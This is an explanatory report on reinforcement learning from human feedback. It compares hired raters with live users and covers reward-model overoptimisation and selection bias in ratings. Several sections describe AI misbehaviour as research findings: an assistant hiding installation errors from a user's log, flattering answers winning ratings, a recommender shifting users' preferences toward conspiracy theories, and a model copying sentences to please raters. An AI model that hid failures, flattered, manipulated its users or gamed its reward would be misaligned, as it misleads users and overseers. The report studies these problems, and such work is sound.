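# Reinforcement learning from human feedback before and after release: testers, hired raters and live users

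## How human feedback trains a model, and where it can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly. Chatbot developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but pretraining does little to make it answer questions well, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. However, people can fairly easily pick the better of two answers, and RLHF uses those choices to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

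The people who pick the better answer may be the developer's employees, contractors, or members of the public using the finished product. Some feedback now comes from programs instead. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the growing use of rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Human judgment matters most where no such program exists, such as in judging tone or whether an answer met the need behind the question.

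### From a comparison to an update

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and their procedure became the standard one. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT the number lay between four and nine.
2. A person ranks the answers. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
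3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Training pushes that number up for answers people preferred and down for answers they rejected.
4. The model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes answers to more prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

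People give their feedback in step 2. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and their rankings covered some 33,000 prompts. Step 4 used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs instead.

Why rank, when a mark out of ten would carry more information? Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction from 2022, gives the usual reason: one person's seven is another's five, so raw marks from many people are noisy and hard to combine. Rankings avoid most of that. To get back from rankings to a number, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it reads

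$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding five to both leaves the probability unchanged.

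Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's score should exceed B's by about 1, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. An even split would give a difference of 0, and a 95-to-5 split would give about 2.9.

A reward model may see only one person's pick for a given pair of answers, so it has to learn their scores gradually. For each comparison, the developers compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. If the model initially scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.5, it gives A a 43% chance of being picked. When a rater picks A, the loss is 0.85, and the training step raises A's score and lowers B's. If A had been ahead by 1, the same pick would have produced a loss of only 0.31. Over many comparisons,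 conflicting picks push the scores in opposite directions, and the difference between them settles near the log odds that raters pick A over B.

The policy then trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers to prompt $x$, $D$ the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over answers $y$ that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those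 probabilities diverge. The developers choose $\beta$, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The second term, the KL penalty, exists because the reward model is only an approximation. Hugging Face warns that without the penalty, the policy can end up writing gibberish that scores well. The size of $\beta$ also matters. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restates a known result: the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. For the score gap of 1 between A and B, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn a mild majority among raters, or a mild error in the reward model, into near-certainty in the trained model.

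Training has become more complex since InstructGPT, and human comparisons are one of several parts of it. As of 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and several developers train separate specialist models and then train a single model to imitate them all.

### The points of entry, in order

The table follows a model from its first training run to its life as a product. The times are rough and vary between companies.

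| Entry point | Who judges | What they see | How soon the judgment arrives | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A classifier or rule that developers built earlier, sometimes from human labels | Existing text, none of it by the model | Before or during the first training run | A score for each sentence or line |
| Written demonstrations | Hired writers | A prompt | Weeks, before fine-tuning | A complete answer to imitate |
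| Hired comparisons | Hired raters with written instructions | Two or more answers, usually to somebody else's question | Weeks, in batches | A choice or ranking |
| In-house testing | Employees, including model designers | A candidate version, in conversations they steer | Hours to days, before release | Impressions, notes, objections |
| Opt-in preview | Users who volunteer | An early version, on their own tasks | Days to weeks, before general release | Comments and ratings |
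| Small A/B test | A small random share of live users | One of two versions, on their own tasks | Days | Averages of ratings, choices and usage |
| Buttons in the product | Live users who decide to press them | An answer to their own question | Seconds, though training may come months later | Thumbs, hearts, choices between two answers |
| Implicit feedback | Live users, who may not know they are judging | An answer or edit they can use or ignore | Seconds to hours | Edits kept, requests rephrased, sessions ended |
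| Repeated updates | Live users of the newest checkpoint (saved version) | Output of the version now in training | Hours | Reactions converted into rewards |

Human judgment enters pretraining indirectly. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran automatic scorers over the training text and, in one of their methods, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each segment. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then asked it for the good kind. For offensive language, the scorer was a classifier trained on labelled comments. For Python code, it was a style checker, which doesn't use anyone's opinion of the particular text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic documents to the pretraining mix, as a complement to later training.

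Writing a demonstration is closer to teaching by example than to giving feedback, since the writer never sees what the model would have done. OpenAI got about 13,000 training prompts for this step from its contractors and its prompt data. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

Collecting comparisons from hired raters is slow mainly because of how the work is arranged, not because of the time it takes to read two answers. In a typical contract, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer discards much of the early data while both sides work out what they want. Raters may use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training commonly reduces each rating to a choice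 between A and B.

Users already contributed at this stage in 2022 by writing prompts. Most InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying OpenAI's models in a test interface, which displayed a notice that their data could be used for training. The contractors who judged the answers had to guess what those customers had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

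The next three rows come largely from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Experienced model designers spend long sessions with each candidate model, which the company calls "vibe checks". If the candidate also passes the formal evaluations, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions and compares the results. OpenAI also proposes an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could give direct feedback before launch.

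After release, feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a rating. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) turn to conversation logs partly because asking for ratings can disrupt users. Logs also cover people who would never press a rating button. But logs are ambiguous. They look the same whether someone closes the window after one answer because they found what they needed or because they gave up.

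### Fresh and stale judgments

The last row of the table depends on the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data. On-policy data is feedback on outputs from the version of the model being updated. Feedback on outputs from an older version or a different model is off-policy. The basic algorithms for step 4 assume on-policy data, because they use the current model's outputs to estimate which way to move its weights. After one update, the old samples are off-policy. Jain (2025) notes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a company training directly on users' reactions therefore has to put each new version in front of users before it can compute the next step.

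A reward model loosens this requirement. In the InstructGPT procedure, the policy writes new answers at every step and the reward model scores them, so the update is on-policy even if the contractors finished their labeling months earlier. But the reward model learned from an earlier checkpoint's answers, and as the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones people judged. Developers respond by collecting new comparisons on newer checkpoints. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean that the answers came from the current family of models.

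In 2022 Hugging Face described the continuous version of RLHF, in which users rank each new policy against its predecessors, as an option for those with a dialogue product and an engaged user base. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, now ships an updated model as often as every five hours.

### One thumbs-up, two uses

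Developers can use feedback as a training signal, to change a model's weights, or as a release check, to help decide whether to ship the model. The table's early rows are mostly training signals, and in-house tests, previews and A/B tests are mostly release checks, but the kind of feedback doesn't determine how developers use it.

A company can use a thumbs-up on an answer to train a model or to choose between versions of it. If the question, answer and rating go into the next training run, they make similar answers slightly more probable. If the company instead counts the rating in an A/B test and releases the version with the better average, the rating changes no weights. OpenAI's 2025 account describes both uses. The company consults thumbs data in A/B tests, and it added a reward based on the same kind of data to the training of the April update. When a company does both, the A/B test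 is a weak check because it measures something close to what the model was trained on.

A release check also shapes what users get, but more coarsely than training does. If a company builds eight candidates and ships the one that users like best, their ratings contribute at most three bits of information to the choice (2³ = 8). A training set of 100,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can contribute up to 100,000 bits, and the training algorithm can find patterns in them that no one at the company has noticed. Much of the argument about live feedback is about using it for training, and evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the other.

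### Ratings without a pair

Hired raters compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas a live user normally sees one answer and either approves of it or doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that most feedback in practice takes this second form. The Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one score from another, so it cannot use a rating of a single answer directly. Neither can direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

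Without a second answer for comparison, a rating also reflects the difficulty of the question and the mood of the rater. These cancel out in a paired comparison, because a hard question makes both answers worse and an irritable rater is equally irritable about both. With single ratings, a mediocre answer to an easy question can get a thumbs-up and a good answer to a hopeless question can get a thumbs-down. A method that takes these ratings at face value will partly learn how hard the questions were and what mood people were in. A company can get pairs from live users by showing two answers side by side, as ChatGPT sometimes has and image generators routinely do, but it then has to generate everything twice and ask people to stop and choose.

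Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, is one method that accepts single ratings. It starts from the quantity $r_\theta = \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model. It compares that with a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. The loss for one rated answer is

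$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big] \;\text{ for a thumbs-up,} \qquad \lambda_{\text{down}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big] \;\text{ for a thumbs-down}$$

so training pushes approved answers above the baseline and disapproved ones below it. In this formula $\beta$ controls how quickly the effect levels off. The weights $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{down}}$ let developers correct for a lopsided supply: with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel losses more keenly than equal gains, although at the default setting both weights are 1 and the asymmetry disappears.

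Because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, a rating that strongly disagrees with the current policy barely changes it. This gives some protection against accidental ratings, but risks ignoring examples that are merely difficult. KTO does not recover the information that a second answer to the same question would have provided. In practice, it uses one $z_0$ for a whole batch of examples, so $z_0$ contains no information about which questions were hard or which users were annoyed. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a later alternative, Binary Classifier Optimization, which treats the task as distinguishing thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones and also works from one rating at a time.

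### What the evidence has to settle

Judgments from testers and from live users could have different advantages and drawbacks for developers in accuracy, coverage, cost, delay, safety and consent. These could also depend on whether developers use the judgments to train a model or to check it for release.

Even before looking at data, there are reasonable arguments for using either hired raters or live users. A hired rater can follow instructions, take time to look things up, and reject an answer that is pleasant but false, but is usually judging answers to someone else's question. A live user knows what they wanted and brings problems no tester would invent. *Position* (2026), a paper on learning after deployment, argues that a developer who largely ignores the reward signals a deployed system receives gives up performance indefinitely. That argument holds only if the signals measure the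 right thing, and users often can't tell whether the answer to their question is true. Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, questioned whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because that invites sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests. A company can give these two jobs to different people when it hires raters, but generally can't when it relies on live users.

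## What theory predicts about different sources of feedback

Feedback can mislead training in at least four ways. People may have judged an older version of the model, those who react may differ from those who don't, people may miss a fault, and the model may change the people who judge it. The second problem arises mainly with live users. The other three also affect feedback from hired raters, though often to a different degree.

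### Out-of-date judgments

Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including kinds of answer that nobody has judged. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the original comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy will then make its answers far longer than anyone wants to read.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for people as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those, and then checked the policies with the gold judge. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score was still improving. For reinforcement learning, the gold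 score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods like DPO, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

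In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that more labels on the old policy's answers help only up to a point. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will converge on the best approximation for those answers, and even unlimited data of that kind leaves it wrong about the new policy's answers. Similarly, the best straight line for one stretch of a curve is usually wrong for the next, and extra points from the first stretch won't correct it. The argument has little force if the reward model is flexible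 enough to capture the preferences exactly, or if the policy barely changes.

One remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues count a comparison more heavily if the new policy is more likely to write its two answers than the old one was. If both answers have become ten times as probable, the comparison counts 100 times as much. This needs no new labels, and it beat standard RLHF on their summarisation and chatbot tasks. But as the policies diverge, a few comparisons get most of the weight, which makes the estimate noisy.

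The more obvious remedy is to collect new judgments. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where a single round peaks, two rounds would give 69% more gain than one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small models and another artificial judge. Over-optimisation decreased, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

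In these simulations, adding new comparisons to the old ones worked better than using only the new ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safer than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover once it had over-optimised. A product that updates its live model every few hours would presumably continue from the latest version, so it may carry forward the effects of earlier over-optimisation even with fresh feedback.

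Live users can supply far more judgments than contractors, but the value of sheer volume seems to fall off quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound on how much true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In their model, choosing a good answer is like picking the highest of many random draws, and the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the achievable gain by about 18%. Their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from an artificial judge, fit this form well, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well. The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it applies to collecting more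 of the same kind of data, not to collecting new comparisons on a changed policy. If the theory is right, the case for live feedback depends more on how fresh and wide-ranging the feedback is than on how much of it there is.

This is true no matter who gives the feedback. Contractors' comparisons of answers from this week's checkpoint are fresher data than a million thumbs-up ratings from last year. A reward model built from user ratings also goes stale like any other if the developer stops updating it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) treats this as a persistent problem and proposes feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that it can keep up with changes in the policy.

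### Who reacts

Hired raters judge every item they are assigned, but live users mostly say nothing. The few who do react can differ from the rest in ways that matter. Take an invented chatbot with a million messages, 10% of them emotional:

| Type of message | Messages | Chance of a reaction | Reactions | Share of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 100,000 | 0.55% | 550 | 55% |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 0.05% | 450 | 45% |
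| All | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |

Emotional conversations make up 10% of messages but 55% of feedback. Suppose a new version is warmer and less precise, and the share of reactions that are positive rises by 10 percentage points in emotional conversations and falls by 5 points everywhere else. If people react as often as before, the overall approval rate rises by 3.25 points. Weighted by messages, it falls by 3.5 points. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions doesn't fix this, because emotional conversations are overrepresented in both groups' feedback. Self-selection can therefore distort a release check as well as a training run.

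The company can easily correct this particular error if it knows the reaction rates. It can count each emotional reaction as 182 messages (1 ÷ 0.0055) and each of the other reactions as 2,000. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) uses this kind of weighting to train and evaluate recommender systems. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a related method for chatbots. The method automatically sorts messages into topics and weights each topic's approval rate by its share of traffic.

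The simple form of the correction assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied people within a topic are equally likely to react, which is probably false. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked users of an online radio service to rate randomly chosen songs. These ratings differed markedly from the ratings of songs the users had picked themselves, and many users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

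When satisfaction affects whether users leave a rating, the ratings alone don't determine the true approval rate. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to leave a rating. Half the ratings will then be thumbs-up. The same would happen if only 50% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to leave a rating, and collecting more ratings would not distinguish the two cases.

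Morandi and Viswanathan show how much this matters in a simulation that treats GPT-4's scores as the truth and adds artificial selection. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with rough prior knowledge of reaction rates was off by 4 to 13 points, and similar models without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33. They suggest that a company can get this knowledge from its feedback channel. That seems optimistic, since counts of thumbs can't distinguish the two cases above. A survey of randomly chosen users would be better evidence, if most of them answered. Without such a survey, a company can try a range of assumptions, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes for preference data in general. For example, if dissatisfied users are between one and four times as likely to react, equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down imply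 that between 50% and 80% of users are satisfied.

The answer also affects how likely users are to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example that people copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in production, notes that thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. A model trained on such data may learn to produce more text that people copy, or to say goodbye more often.

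Hired raters avoid most of this because they don't choose what to rate. But somebody chooses the raters and the prompts, and too many coding questions distort the average just as too many emotional reactions do. The company controls that choice and can draw prompts at random from real traffic.

### What the judge can see

A person can't penalise a fault they don't notice. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study how this affects a policy trained on the judgments of someone who sees only part of what happened. In their example, an AI assistant installs graphics software while the user reads a log. A failed installation normally produces an error in the log, but the assistant can run the command in a way that discards error messages.

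A user who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant never tried an installation or tried and hid the failure. If the user tends to assume it never tried, an empty log looks better than an error. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant hides errors, so hiding them can only improve its apparent record. Training on this user's choices therefore favours hiding errors, unless the user is suspicious enough of empty logs.

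The general result follows from an identity. Let $J$ be a policy's true average performance and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its performance as the judge perceives it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the judge overestimates the policy and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose it arrives at a policy that looks better than a truly optimal one but performs worse. The gap between appearance and performance has grown, so either $E^{+}$ has gone up or $E^{-}$ has gone down. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, a term that doesn't require the model to have any intention to deceive. The second, when it comes at a cost to real performance, is overjustification. An example is an assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

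The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that judges choose according to the value they expect given what they saw, and that training finds the optimum. Real judges are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues don't expect that to improve matters. The conclusion would be weaker if judges saw more or if the algorithm accounted for what they missed. Lang and colleagues tried such an algorithm on four small test cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the adjusted version found it in three, one of which they attribute to luck. But the adjustment requires knowing what people believe when they see an incomplete record, and in some cases even knowing this perfectly isn't enough.

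Hired raters and live users both lack some of the information they need to judge an answer, and it isn't obvious which group is more limited. A developer can give a rater the full log, a search engine and an hour to check the answer, while most ChatGPT users who press a thumbs-up haven't read the web pages the answer drew on. But a rater will never find out whether the advice worked, and the user may know by the next morning. A button press within seconds doesn't reflect what the user learns later, but delayed feedback, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit, can reflect some of it.

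### Changing the judge

This section has so far assumed that the judges' preferences are fixed. In practice, a policy can also earn more reward if its outputs change what people want or who is around to react. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs.

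A product's approval rating can rise without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose 70 of its 100 users like it and 30 don't. If 20 of the critics leave, approval rises from 70% to 87.5%. The product can also change the tastes of the people who stay, for example by repeatedly showing them one kind of news until they want more of it.

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender in which both effects occurred by design, and trained it to predict clicks. They then added an outer loop that ran 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The recommenders had the same target with and without the loop, but the loop favored those whose users had become easier to predict.

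The same logic should apply to release checks. Even a company that never trains on user reactions is running a slow outer loop if it keeps releasing whichever version gets the best ratings after a month. The effect should be weaker, because the company makes far fewer selections than a training algorithm does. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in their simplest tests but failed in the news recommender.

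Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask when an AI system gets more reward by changing a person's preferences. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100, but it also converts him, and each later exposure gives +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so over three or more steps, converting Bob gives more reward than leaving him alone. They prove a more general version for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

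Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which earns its reward at once and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait. Regularly retraining the reward model isn't a reliable fix either, because Bob, once converted, will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. Each either leaves room for unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. Some products, such as a tutor, are also meant to influence their users.

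Paid raters are open to influence as well. They judge an answer after reading it, so flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission can win a comparison. However, a rater usually moves on to an unrelated task, while a live user may return every day for months and act on the advice in between. Slow forms of influence, like Bob's conversion, therefore have more time to work on live users. Whether training would reinforce them depends on how the developer assigns reward. An answer that takes a week to have its effect can get extra reward if the developer rewards the user's return next month, but not if each answer is credited only for the reaction to that answer.

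Later experiments with simulated vulnerable users test whether training actually produces manipulative strategies. Real ratings also provide a hint. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that Claude users favourably rate conversations that could undermine their own judgment, at least in the short term.

### How a second signal can reverse a ranking

Developers rarely have to choose between raters and users, and may prefer to combine their scores. That sounds like a safe compromise, but it can change which answer wins. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. With invented scores:

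| Answer | Raters' score | Users' score | Combined score with user weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | $0.8 - 0.4w$ |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.7 | $0.5 + 0.2w$ |

The candid and flattering answers both score 0.6 at $w = 0.5$. The candid answer scores higher when $w$ is below 0.5, by 0.06 at $w = 0.4$, and the flattering answer scores higher when $w$ is above 0.5, by the same margin at $w = 0.6$.

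A weak KL penalty (a small $\beta$) magnifies even a 0.06 difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.02$ and two answers that started out equally likely, the ideal policy gives the answer with the 0.06 lead about 20 times as often as the other. If that lead passes from the candid answer to the flattering one, the ratio reverses, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer.

The influence of the users' scores depends on their spread as well as their nominal weight. If the scores were twice as spread out, with a gap of 0.6 between the answers instead of 0.3, the ranking would flip at $w = 1/3$. A developer who adds a user signal at low weight therefore also needs to check its scale on the kinds of question where users and raters disagree. An average over all questions could hide the reversal, because users and raters may well agree on most of them.

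If the flattering answer were instead a software fix that looks clumsy to a rater but works on the user's machine, the same reversal would be an improvement. Adding user feedback helps where users know something that raters don't, and does harm where users are easier than raters to please or mislead. A developer can't tell from the combined score which is happening.

### How large the effects are

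These arguments mostly establish the direction of an effect and give little information about its size. The identity from Lang and colleagues holds whether the hidden errors are trivial or disastrous. Carroll and colleagues show that influence can be optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead, but not that a chatbot trained on a few thousand reactions would learn it. The over-optimisation curves do include numbers, but these come from artificial judges, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits any gap between what people choose and what they really want.

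As an example of selection effects, Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system with 34% approval in the raw feedback and 83% after correction. The example comes from their own earlier filing, and the 83% figure depends on the assumptions behind the correction.

Moving from contractors to live users may give a developer fresher judgments and knowledge of whether the advice worked, but it may also bring a self-selected sample and more opportunity for influence. To judge whether the move is worthwhile, the developer has to measure how quickly a reward model's errors grow as the policy changes, how reaction rates vary with topic and satisfaction, how many serious faults each group misses, and how much people change through months of use.

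## Experiments with hired raters before release

A developer who hires raters chooses the people, prompts and instructions, and can change one of these and measure the result. Most published experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2022. The models were very weak by 2026 standards, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the difficulties researchers had with raters remain.

### Labels during training or in advance

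In theory, training should work better when raters judge a model's current outputs rather than its earlier ones. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 774 million weights. They had it continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Raters hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. In the "offline" runs, the raters judged only the original model's outputs, before training began. In the "online" runs, they kept judging outputs from the newest version, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

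For the style tasks it made no difference. With 5,000 labels, raters were about equally likely to prefer either model's text. For summaries, where each method used 60,000 labels, raters preferred the online model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction puts the Reddit figure at 71%.)

This fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Human labels were too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run several times, and results can vary a lot between runs by chance. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels lost 60 to 40 to one with 30,000. That gap is almost as large as the online advantage, and there is little reason to expect more labels to make a model worse.

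Ziegler and colleagues recommended against collecting labels fully online. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training all had to run together, so a bug in one broke the others. Quality control was also too slow, because by the time Scale identified a careless rater, that person's labels might already have shaped the reward model. They proposed collecting labels in batches instead, by freezing the policy, gathering judgments on its outputs, retraining, and repeating.

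One bug from these experiments is now often cited as a warning. The instructions for the cheerful-style task told raters to reject sexually explicit text even if it was cheerful. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text raters liked least. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

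The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. Better raters would not have helped, because the more consistently they rejected explicit text, the more clearly the reversed reward would have favoured it. The raters had no way to report that something had gone badly wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater stop the training run. The bug spoiled an experiment, but if a company updates a live product every few hours, a similar bug could reach users before anyone at the company has read the new model's output.

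### Getting raters to judge the right thing

Raters preferred the online model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This result worried the researchers, and the explanation was that the model copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying only the first three sentences.

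Copying made sense as a strategy because the instructions called for accuracy, and copied sentences usually stay true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers wanted a model that could summarise in its own words, and they never told the raters to penalise copying. They suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that was the fastest way to confirm that it was accurate.

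Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved to batches and worked much more closely with their raters. They paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison. New raters went through paid training, which sometimes showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers. Raters also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

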